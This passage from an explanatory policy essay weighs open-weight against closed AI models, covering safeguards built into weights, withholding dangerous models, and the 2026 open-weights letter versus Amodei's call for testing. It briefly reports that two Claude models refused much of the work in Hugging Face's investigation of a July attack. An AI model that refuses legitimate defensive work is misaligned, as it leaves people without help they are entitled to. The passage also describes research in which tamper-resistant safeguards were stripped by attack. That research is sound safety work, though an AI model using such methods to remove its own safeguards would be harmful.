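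The other alternative is to withhold dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues say that developers must not release a model if they cannot do so safely. Tampering cannot undo this measure unless the weights leak, but it protects people only while other developers also withhold dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was ahead of Opus 4 on a combined score of general ability. They add that this score does not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so it does not show that R1 was equally dangerous.

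Casper and colleagues accept that some models might enable serious misuse even with safeguards, but they warn that keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. Developers would need some way to tell the two kinds apart.

Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree because AI-enabled biological weapons threaten it too. That may be right, but if one important developer stayed out of the agreement, its releases would still determine the baseline against which marginal risk is measured.

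These approaches fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for funding more than one. DNA screening seems an especially safe investment because it would be useful even if every safeguard in the weights failed. Withholding matters most for abilities that society isn't ready to defend against. Safeguards in the weights are most clearly useful for preventing accidents, which neither of the other approaches addresses well.

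### Whether openness helps safeguards

More than 200 organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that urges American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They include Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to join.

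The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe either. Attackers can breach or misuse them, outsiders may be unable to detect their failures, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights, like open-source software, let many more people find faults and build safeguards.

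Much of the research on safeguards supports this. Qi and colleagues were able to show that TAR was weaker than its designers had reported because they could attack the model themselves. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying the inner workings of Google's open-weight Gemma models. They also cite a US government agency's view that openly published security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, and that many attackers would get such tools anyway.

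Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that a closed model's guardrails can themselves be a security problem. It cites Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, in which two Claude models refused much of the work and the company turned to a compressed version of GLM-5.2. The article claims that only the developers' own staff examine the inner workings of closed models. This underrates outside testing, since AISI and CAISI have tested closed models with their external safeguards switched off. But outsiders need the developer's permission for that kind of access unless the weights are open.

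Amodei, writing for Anthropic, agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. The signatories were more cautious than his reply suggests, at least about safety. They wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

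The comparison with open-source software is weakest for repairs, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not install a fixed version. Publishing a weakness therefore helps developers improve the next model but also helps attackers who already have the current one. Openness has clearly helped researchers discover that safeguards fail, but it has done much less to protect anyone from models already released.

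Researchers have to find the failures before anyone can build something better, as supporters of openness can argue, but this does not require releasing the most capable models. Most of the tampering experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Larger models may behave differently, though, and DeepSeek R1 was valuable to researchers because it was close to the frontier. How strong a model researchers need depends on how far results from small models carry over to large ones, and there is still little evidence on this.

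Publishing weights is only one kind of openness. Casper and colleagues put more emphasis on openness about methods, evaluations and results, which most developers in their survey had not provided. However, Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing training data can make it easier to retrain a model for misuse.

Both sides have commercial interests. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of lobbying against Chinese competitors that threaten its closed-model business. Amodei denied it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and several other signatories earn money by hosting them. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to check each side's claims against test results.

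Both sides want rigorous testing, but they differ over what should justify a restriction. Microsoft and the other signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests to identify dangers before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm avoids blocking models that would never have hurt anyone, and it may be reasonable for a closed model because the provider can still withdraw it. Withdrawing an open-weight model at that point would not stop the people responsible for the harm, because they already have their own copies.
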